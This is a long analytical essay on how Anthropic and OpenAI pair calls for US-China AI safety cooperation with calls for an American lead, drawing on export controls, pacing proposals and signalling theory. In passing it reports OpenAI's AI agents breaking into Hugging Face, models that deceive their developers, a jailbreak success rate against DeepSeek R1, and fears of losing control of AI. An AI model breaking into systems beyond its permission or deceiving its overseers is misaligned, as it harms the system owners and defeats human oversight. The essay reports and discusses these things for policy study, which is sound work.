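# AI developers that call for international safety cooperation while urging the United States to win the AI race

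## The two messages and the companies that send them

The American companies that build the most capable AI models want governments, including China's, to cooperate on keeping advanced AI safe. They also want the United States to stay ahead of China in building it, and the two aims seem to conflict. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, openly support both. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, set the two positions side by side in September 2026, a week before the Chinese president Xi Jinping visited Washington. Both companies restrict access to their products in China and call protecting America's lead a national-security imperative.

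OpenAI announced that from 9 July 2024 it would block Chinese traffic to its application programming interface (API), which outside developers use to build on its models, Caixin reported in *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). China had long blocked ChatGPT itself, and Chinese developers had used the API to get around that block, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*.

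In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic barred businesses more than half owned by firms based in China, wherever they operate, from using its services. Its main reasons were that Chinese law can compel such businesses to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve competing models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In the same notice, Anthropic asked the US government for strong export controls and faster energy projects in the United States.

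Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier developers, companies whose AI models are the most capable of the day or close to it. Most of what they say about China either calls for international cooperation on safety or urges the United States to win the AI race.

### The cooperation message

The cooperation message is a company's public support for safety talks, shared limits, inspections or institutions that involve rival states. A safety pact only among American companies, or only among democracies, does not qualify.

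Expert dialogue is the least demanding form of cooperation because it leaves each country free to build whatever it likes. Scientists and company staff from rival states can meet in track-two talks, which are unofficial and cannot commit governments, while officials exchange warnings about accidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for fast, accurate incident reports and secure channels to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

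Agreed red lines would take away some of that freedom by ruling out certain actions for both sides. Altman described one in an interview that Ma (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*. He said neither country should risk losing control of an AI system in order to beat the other. He thought a pact could fit on a single page. It would set rules for development, testing and monitoring that developers must meet before they proceed, and it would give oversight to both countries or to an international body. Although the rules may well fit on a page, the oversight is much harder to specify. Altman also said that a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, would probably not be enough.

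Some proposals call for a new institution modeled on one of two existing ones. One model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. More than twenty states, mostly European, fund it jointly, and their scientists share its accelerators. A CERN for AI would pool money, computing power and researchers in one international project. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested something similar, though not by that name. It said major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. This is a drastic idea for a company, because its most valuable work would move into a body it does not own.

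The other model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something similar for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would have authority over any project above a set threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment, and track chips and electricity use to find large projects. OpenAI wanted models below the threshold left alone and said the systems then on sale were well below it, so the proposal would not have restricted any of its products at the time. The nuclear precedent is mixed. Quartz pointed out that North Korea joined the IAEA in 1974 and left in 1994,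 and that the agency has struggled to keep up with inspections as budgets shrank and nuclear technology spread.

Finally there is coordinated pacing. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's 2023 text mentioned a version of it, an agreed yearly limit on the growth of capability at the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made it the centre of an essay three years later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed coordination first among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. (Pacing the Frontier is also the name of a public statement that employees of AI companies have signed.)

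### The race message

The race message is a company's public call for the United States or its allies to gain or keep a lead in AI over China. Companies usually combine it with a request.

Export controls are the best known of these requests. These US rules restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, especially to China. The Biden administration introduced the broad version in October 2022. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. The reasoning is that a government that controls those sales can slow a rival's AI without having to restrict the rival's software or scientists.

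A second group of requests is for new power plants, grid connections and data centres in the United States, with quick permits for all of them. A third concerns regulation. Companies and the groups they fund argue that safety rules would give China the lead, or that Congress should replace state laws with one federal standard. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the race message, gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead.

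The fourth request is for help spreading American AI abroad. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defined winning as the world running on American technology rather than China's. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan took much the same view.

Nothing obliges a company to want all four, and chip controls divide the industry. Anthropic wants them tighter. In July 2026 it argued that Chinese competitors were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, has called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also pushed back against stronger controls, according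 to Transformer. (A trade group's position is a compromise, and it does not prove that each member holds it.)

Both camps speak of an American victory, but they define the lead differently. Anthropic treats it as a gap in capability and argues that selling chips to China would shrink it. Nvidia treats it as a share of the world market, which it argues the United States would lose by refusing to sell. Each position also suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips to developers and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would buy them.

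The companies also differ on regulation. Anthropic supports chip controls but not lighter rules. Amodei asks governments to require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access. In its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI used the race message to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. The submission mentioned China more than thirty times, by Transformer's count.

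Observers disagree about how far China is running the race that these companies describe. Transformer notes that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using the technology across the economy and never mentions superintelligence. This is a fair reason not to take the companies' picture of Beijing on trust, but a weaker reason to think that there is no contest, because a state can care about its position at the frontier without publishing a plan to reach superintelligence first. By September 2026 the Associated Press was describing the United States and China as competing for a decisive advantage.

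A single document can carry both messages. On 21 September 2026 OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposes shared global standards for testing AI systems and reporting incidents. One section is headed "The United States should lead". Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, summed up the proposal as a call for an international coalition led by Washington. A reader in Beijing could take that as an invitation to join or as a claim that the United States ranks above other countries.

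### The companies and the governments that listen

Four companies matter most here. OpenAI, led by Altman, has proposed international control of AI since 2023. Researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them founded Anthropic, which Amodei leads. Google builds the Gemini models at its laboratory Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI and sells computing power and AI software to businesses and governments, so it has a stake in frontier AI even when another company trains the model.

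The companies are addressing a US government that has no single view. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI. That same week, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was arranging talks with China on AI risk. The Commerce Department administers the export controls, and Congress can rewrite them.

The Chinese government also pays attention to these messages. Its foreign ministry criticised Amodei's September essay within two days of publication. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the state-run Global Times counted twelve mentions of China in the essay.

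One reason for a foreign government to care what American AI companies say is that any limit on training or releasing the most capable American models would have to take effect inside the companies that build them. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that Beijing privately fears that model, a closed system to which China has no access.

The companies also advise their own government. In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, the reporter Curi (2026) predicted that industry recommendations would heavily inform the American approach to coordinating with China on AI risk. But Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had discussed warning each other of serious AI incidents the weekend before OpenAI published its proposals on incident reporting, so the timing does not show that the idea came from OpenAI.

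A company also knows its own plans, including what it will train next, how quickly, and under what conditions it would really stop. A rival state would like to know these things and has few ways of finding out. However, the company cannot commit the US government to an agreement. Altman can propose a treaty with China, but he cannot sign one or lift export controls in return for one.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

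- May 2023: OpenAI proposes an IAEA-like authority for superintelligence and raises the idea of a limit on the yearly growth of AI capability.
- July 2024: OpenAI blocks API access from China.
- October 2024: Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* calls for an "entente" of democracies that advances quickly and restricts rivals' access to chips.
- January 2025: Trump takes office and revokes Biden's executive order on AI; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model on the same day.
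- March 2025: OpenAI submits its recommendations for the AI Action Plan.
- July 2025: The White House publishes the plan, with global dominance in AI as its stated aim.
- September 2025: Anthropic bars companies under majority Chinese ownership.
- January 2026: Amodei urges democracies to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe, in an essay that Semafor summarised.
- July 2026: OpenAI's AI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; Anthropic calls for tighter export controls.
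- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agree with him within a day, according to Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.
- 21 September 2026: OpenAI asks the United States to lead a coalition on AI standards.
- 23 September 2026: Altman and Amodei address the UN Security Council.
- 26 September 2026: China and the United States announce a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026); the White House name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
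- October 2026: AI companies sign Trump's voluntary safety pact, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*.
- 11 November 2026: Bessent says that the United States will discuss superintelligence with China at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).
- 30 November 2026: OpenAI proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

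### Two questions

It is hard to tell which of the two messages guides a company's decisions without access to its private deliberations. ABC News observed that in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in the week or so after their leaders called for a slower pace. A sceptic will see the releases as hypocrisy, but they are also what one would expect from a sincere company, because Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting technical progress.

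The second question is which message a rival government believes. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by the Global Times, called Amodei's position contradictory because Amodei asks for China's cooperation and for curbs on China in the same essay. Officials in Beijing have to decide whether to answer the request for cooperation, prepare for the race, or do both.

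## Whether leading and cooperating can be pursued together

Xiang Ligang accused Amodei of contradiction, which is only one way the two messages could conflict. Messages contradict each other when they cannot both be true. A company would contradict itself if it told Congress that China will break any agreement on AI and told the United Nations that an agreement with China would work. Anthropic has not done that. It asks for China's cooperation and for limits on China's chips, and wanting both is logically consistent.

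Anthropic's chief executive comes closer to contradicting himself on a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. He may still consider a pause infeasible because he expects that nobody will meet this condition. His support is harder to reconcile with "undesirable", because a global freeze would remove only one of his three reasons against a pause, that authoritarian states must not build AI first. His other two reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would still apply.

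Trying to lead can interfere with cooperation even if the two aims are consistent in principle. Suppose the United States and China later agree to limit large training runs, and inspectors check compliance by counting chips. Counting is easier if a few well-known companies make nearly all the chips. Export controls would protect the American lead, but they also give China a reason to build up its own chip industry. Foreign inspectors would find that industry's output harder to track, which would weaken the agreement.

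Trying to stay ahead of China can also make an offer of cooperation harder to believe. Washington might sincerely offer Beijing a joint study of dangerous AI behaviour in the same week that an American official tells Congress the goal is to keep China behind. Both policies could go ahead, but Chinese officials who read the testimony may decide that the study is a trick to slow them down. Amodei's September essay runs this risk. He writes that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", as quoted in the Associated Press article *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). He also hopes that new restrictions would widen America's lead "over the next 3-5 years", as quoted by the Global Times.

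Some kinds of cooperation conflict with leading more than others. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents while the export controls stayed in force, and Amodei applauded the agreement in a footnote. Warning another country about an accident does not change who is ahead. Pacing AI development conflicts more directly with leading because it limits the progress that a lead depends on.

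### Amodei's position from 2024 to 2026

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed that democracies form an "entente", or alliance, to gain at least a temporary advantage in AI. Its members would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly and delay their adversaries' access to chips. They would use AI to become militarily superior and would share its benefits with countries that joined them. He hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting this bargain than competing. Cooperation with China would therefore come at the end of the plan, on terms set by the entente.

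After DeepSeek's releases in January 2025, Amodei called export controls "even more existentially important", as quoted by ChinaTalk. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote mainly about the dangers of AI itself, including models that deceive their developers or help people make biological weapons. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he thought at the time that a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. But he wanted limits on how democracies use AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his rule that they should use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries.

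Anthropic's fullest statement on China is *2028*, published in May 2026. It describes two imagined futures. In one, tighter controls have put American models 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese companies are winning customers in much of the world with cheap, adequate products. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts in principle, and it expects those talks to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

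The following month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* expanded the entente into a coalition. Members would share chips freely with one another, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, and defend each other. The coalition would gradually admit countries less naturally aligned with it, provided they meet its standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

In September, Amodei reversed his position on speed because, he said, AI had begun to accelerate the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He kept his position on chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the essay he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. In the November essay, he likewise wants the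 United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

Chip controls appear throughout the series. In 2024, the plan was for the democracies to advance quickly, and China might eventually agree to cooperate. By late 2026, the plan was for the democracies to slow down, which required China's cooperation.

### The argument for negotiating from a lead

The two messages are connected by the view that a state should negotiate from a lead, first securing an advantage over its rival and then seeking an agreement. Anthropic does not present this as a formal argument, but its documents contain four premises for it.

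1. A close race makes companies and governments less careful.
2. Export controls and measures against distillation can give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.
3. A lead of that size provides time for safety work and leverage over Beijing.
4. Beijing will then prefer an agreement to further competition.

Anthropic states the last of these only in a weak form, as a claim about when talks are most likely to succeed.

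**A close race discourages caution.** Anthropic argues that companies with rivals just behind them will release models sooner and test them less, and that governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The point about governments is easy to believe, since opponents of California's SB 1047 appealed to that fear. Anthropic's figures give reasons to worry about a Chinese lead, but they do not show that a narrow gap makes anyone careless. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. When US government testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

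American companies also race one another, and a bigger lead over China would not end that race. Amodei wrote in January that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI systems acting on their own. The United States was already ahead of China when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The best reply is that Congress can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones, and that it will be more willing to act once it stops worrying that China will overtake the United States. That is a fair reply, but it makes the benefit of the lead depend on Congress actually restraining American companies.

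Controls can secure the US lead. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that China was generally thought to be about seven months behind. Kyle Chan, in testimony for the same hearing, put the gap at several months or more. Anthropic's target would be 1.7 to 3.4 times the seven-month estimate.

The argument that leading and cooperating can be pursued together depends on the American advantage in chips. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate committee that, of the factors the United States controls, access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools could do the most to help China close the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to another study Anthropic cites, the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if the United States tightened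 its restrictions.

An obvious objection is that China has faced broad controls since 2022 and is still only months behind. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies smuggle chips, rent computing power in Southeast Asia (which the American rules did not cover when Anthropic wrote in May) and distil American models. Federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic's explanation accounts well for China's progress so far, but it gives less reason for optimism about a longer American lead, which would require governments to stop practices they have so far failed to stop. Amodei's own September forecast applied only if companies and the government carried out the measures well.

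A second objection is that Chinese developers who are short of chips will learn to do more with fewer. Anthropic answers that researchers also need chips to discover efficient methods, so an advantage in computing power compounds. I find no strong evidence in its paper that ingenuity would not partly offset this effect, but the general point is sound.

 If the advantage does compound, though, China faces a gap that keeps growing, which makes the fourth premise harder to defend.

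**A lead gives time and leverage.** *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical commentary, summarised Amodei's September essay as saying that development in democracies can slow only by the size of their lead. If the rival does not slow at all, a lead of seven months allows a slowdown of at most seven months. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic had hoped in May for a lead of about that length.

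The United States cannot use the same months of its lead both for safety work and as leverage in negotiations with China. If American companies use twelve months of an eighteen-month lead for safety work, six months remain. That is less than the lead Mahmood described in April, and close to the "neck-and-neck" future that Anthropic warns about. The pressure to cut corners would return and most of the leverage would be gone. Washington could negotiate first and slow down later, but safety researchers would then get no extra time during the talks. The United States can slow down and keep its full lead only if China slows too, which is a good reason for Washington to want an agreement early.

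Anthropic expects a large lead to help Washington win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. Such leverage usually requires something that one side can offer or withhold, and chips are the obvious candidate. But if the United States restricts chip sales whatever China does, Beijing gains nothing by bargaining for them. The coalition described in Amodei's June essay partly addresses this problem, because a country that met its standards would get chips. Those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression, so China could join only if the Communist Party changed how it governs.

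**The rival will then prefer agreement.** A sensible argument for this is that a country that expects to fall further behind should want to freeze the gap while it is still small. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it in second place permanently. They still want the United States to use the threat of throttling to obtain a mutual deal, but such a threat works only if Washington is willing to drop it in return.

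Bauschard raises a more alarming possibility, that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. The lead may also be unnecessary. Kyle Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for human-level AI. If he is right, they would give up less by accepting a limit on frontier AI than Anthropic supposes, and they might accept one without first falling further behind.

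### Three critics

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the whole strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He thinks companies are closer to building AI that surpasses people than to knowing how to control it, so he expects whichever country builds it first to lose control of it and both countries to suffer. He calls this a suicide race, unlike an ordinary arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He proposes instead that each government impose binding safety standards on its own companies out of self-interest, and that the two governments then press other countries to do the same.

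This requires less trust than a treaty, since the United States has reason to prevent an American company from losing control of its AI even if China does nothing. Whether Tegmark is right depends mostly on how difficult control is. A lead might provide enough time if control takes one or two years of extra work. If it takes decades, no lead that export controls could produce would be long enough, and developing the AI first would be worthless.

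In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in Current Affairs, Nathan Robinson objects that Amodei's January essay never discusses the security dilemma. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds and the first feels threatened in turn. The two can come close to war even if neither wants it. The word "entente" reminds Robinson of the alliances before the First World War, when a local conflict drew in one country after another.

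Robinson also argues that repression at home does not make a government dangerous abroad. He would judge countries by their aggression instead, and on that measure he considers the United States the greater threat, citing its wars since Vietnam and its seizure of Venezuela's president. The distinction between repression and aggression is a good one, but Robinson is too quick to trust Beijing. He counts China's warnings against a Cold War mentality in its favour, although any state that is behind has an interest in calling for restraint. Anthropic also does not base its case only on repression. It describes Chinese military use of AI for drone swarms and cyberattacks.

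Even if China is untrustworthy, however, the security dilemma arises whenever Chinese officials cannot tell American defence from preparation for attack, and with AI the two can be almost identical. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, but it also warns that China could have used such a model to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" when the other side brought out a Gatling gun. The company uses the remark to show why Washington must act quickly, but the remark also shows how an American lead looks from China.

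The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, would put the steps in a different order. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this proposal, if the talks fail and Beijing seems determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they can without losing, while Washington tries to slow China down.

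Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about time. He thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei's November proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If these estimates are right, an agreement with China is necessary, and waiting for a bigger lead uses up time that the negotiators need.

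The plan's weakness is that China could keep talking without slowing down. A complete six-month pause could use up nearly all of a seven-month lead. The fallback limits the damage, but someone in Washington has to decide that the talks have failed, and a Chinese government that wanted to catch up would have good reason to prolong them.

### The case for keeping the lead

The strongest reason to accept these risks is that a Chinese lead might be impossible to undo. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove this limit, and Amodei thinks the resulting repression could be permanent. Jack Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, made the related argument to a House committee that AI systems reflect the societies that build them.

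Bauschard accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI could escape human control and then treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. The passage Bauschard quotes largely resolves this objection, because Amodei's argument requires only one of these dangers to be real. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that even if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily.

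The other main argument that leading and cooperating are compatible concerns verification. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic wrote that a pause would require well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. No inspection system will catch everything. If a country could gain twelve months on an equal rival by hiding a forbidden project, it would end up a year ahead. But if the rival had started eighteen months ahead, the rival would still lead by six months. A country that is ahead can therefore sign an agreement with imperfect inspections that would be too dangerous if it were level with its rival.

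This is a better argument for a lead than the one about leverage, but it applies only to the country that is ahead. The country that is behind has no such margin and would need very thorough inspections of the leader. Evaluators embedded in American companies would help only if Beijing believed their reports. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, the Toda Peace Institute's reply to Amodei's June essay, recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition.

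### An eighteen-month lead seen from both sides

Suppose that in January 2028 an American company builds a model that can break into almost any computer network, and that Chinese companies will need until July 2029 to match it. American officials see the eighteen-month gap as a period of safety. They can spend a year testing the model and repairing the networks it could attack, and still be six months ahead. They can also offer Beijing talks without fearing that a delay will lose them the lead.

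Chinese officials see an eighteen-month period in which the United States can enter their networks and they cannot respond in kind. They do not know whether the American company is testing its model or using it to build the next one. If it is building the next one, then by July 2029 they will have caught up only with where the Americans used to be. Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. An eighteen-month gap is half as long, but it would hardly reassure Chinese officials.

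China could negotiate, but it could also smuggle more chips, distil more American models or put pressure on Taiwan. Any of these would confirm American officials' existing fears. The Americans might then cut short their year of testing, although neither side wanted this.

Some people in Chinese AI already reason this way. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translated a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that he had no choice but to join the arms race, because other companies would develop their models even if he stopped. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone, and he asked readers to imagine a future in which Anthropic controlled it forever. One researcher's post is not Chinese policy, but his objection to a permanent lead resembles the one that Goldstein and Salib expect from Beijing.

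The US government could answer that objection by saying when its lead would end, for instance by promising to relax chip controls once inspections had worked for a set period. Amodei acknowledged in 2024 that the entente's advantage might be temporary. But in the better of Anthropic's two futures for 2028, the American lead is still growing, and the company describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line. If the lead had a known end, Chinese officials could weigh accepting it against the drawbacks of racing, but they have much less reason to wait out a lead that the United States intends to extend.

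## What makes a statement believable to a rival government

If the United States promised to end its lead, Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the promise. They face the same problem when an American company asks for cooperation, because a company that planned to exploit China's restraint would have good reason to make the same request. Political scientists have studied this problem since the Cold War, mostly as it arises between governments.

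Such statements are often "cheap talk", meaning that the sender loses nothing by making them and is not bound by them afterwards. A chief executive can call for a treaty at the United Nations, or tell Congress that America must win, without giving anything up.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action, such as a promise or a diplomatic note, whose meaning rests on an understanding between sender and receiver. Deceivers can send signals as easily as honest people can. An index is evidence about an actor that an observer trusts because the actor cannot easily fake it. According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis combined the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people manage impressions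 with Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining.

A company's press release in favour of slower AI development is a signal. Its chip orders for the coming year are an index, because it needs the chips to train much larger models and is unlikely to spend billions of dollars on them just to mislead observers. But Jervis also recognised that actors learn to manipulate indices. A company that knew Beijing was watching its chip orders could rent computing power through another firm instead.

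*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes a related distinction for AI organisations, which give off "natural" signals by going about their business. Outsiders may find it hard to judge whether a company's formal commitments are credible, because the work is so complex. The paper suggests they might do better to assess the company's trustworthiness from other evidence.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

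A sender can also make a signal more believable by accepting a loss or the risk of one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to do this. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually through a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. They can also sink costs by spending something up front that they cannot get back, as when they mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do not always behave as the model predicts.

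Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct changes it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that these two differences allow four combinations, two of which Fearon left out. The first is the installment cost, which the sender will incur in future whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. The second is the reducible cost, which the sender incurs at once but partly recovers by following through.

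Jervis was puzzled that governments take seriously signals that are cheap and do little for a country's military position, such as the steps President Kennedy took during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Reducible costs help to explain why they do. One of Kennedy's steps was a civil defence programme with fallout shelters. Shelters would not have helped the United States win a war over Berlin, but they would have made such a war less terrible to fight, which made his threat to fight more believable.

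Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war against Country Z over territory, and that the threat carried a cost to X of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then judged whether X would carry it out. With sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than none, while a cost of 10 was much more convincing. Reducible costs were the only kind that made the threat more credible at each step. The experiment is weak evidence about how Chinese officials would judge a promise from Anthropic, because the participants were ordinary Americans judging threats between invented countries. Quek does cite earlier research in which elites responded to costly signals much as the public did. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that small sacrifices earn a company much trust.

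### Who else would have done it

An act is evidence of good intentions only if a sender with other intentions would be less likely to perform it, however large or expensive the act is. According to Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a dishonest sender must lose something by sending a credible signal, though an honest one may lose nothing.

A company that agrees to a limit on training and lets inspectors into its data centres loses little except some secrecy if it means to respect the limit. If it is planning a forbidden training run, it has to give up the run. The inspections are informative because of this difference, and they would be just as informative if an honest company lost nothing by allowing them.

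Even a very expensive act can be worthless as evidence of sincerity. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, imagine a United States that is close to an overwhelming advantage in AI and wants to persuade its rivals not to attack before it gets there. A peaceful United States would accept large losses to prevent that attack. An aggressive one would accept losses at least as large, because the attack would also end its chance to dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore cannot use sunk or installment costs to tell the two apart. The same could be true of a company that hoped China would slow down while the company pressed ahead, since looking cooperative would be worth the expense.

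People do not always apply this test. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) ran an experiment in which some promises took more effort to send than others. Recipients trusted the high-effort promises more often, but the people who sent them were no more trustworthy. When Bradley asked them directly, however, recipients did not say that the high-effort promises were more reliable.

### Reassuring a distrustful rival

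Much of this theory concerns threats, but the cooperation message is meant to reassure a rival by convincing it that one does not intend to exploit its restraint. The standard account of reassurance comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

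The reasoning depends on the size of the first concession. A state that wants lasting cooperation will accept some risk that its rival will take advantage of it. A state that wants to exploit its rival may also make a small concession to get a chance to cheat on something larger. The concession therefore has to be too large for an exploitative state to find worthwhile, but small enough for a cooperative state to risk. Kydd's main example, which he developed further in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, was Mikhail Gorbachev, who took a series of dramatic and often unilateral steps to disengage from Europe in the late 1980s. An expansionist Soviet leader would not have taken these steps, and they eventually persuaded even very suspicious Western observers. The laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the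 effects that Kydd's model predicts.

Yoder is less optimistic. He argues that reassurance is harder than showing resolve, though still possible. Several of his reasons apply to AI companies.

A rising state may cooperate only because it is still weak. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China's cooperation reflected its real aims or a wish to avoid opposition while it grew stronger. Chinese officials can now wonder the same about an American developer that leads by only a few months.

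Sincere governments and companies may also avoid large concessions. Just as a country that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to the others, a company that slows down to reassure Beijing risks losing ground to its American competitors. If sincere companies therefore make only small gestures, insincere ones can easily copy them.

Tying hands is also difficult, because it works only if someone will punish the sender for breaking its word. Voters may punish a president who backs down from a threat, but they are less likely to object when a president withdraws a concession to an adversary. The experiments Yoder cites found this punishment weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent, but Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment that found such punishment could make assurances credible. A company faces a similar problem with its investors, who might be pleased if it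 abandoned a promise to slow down.

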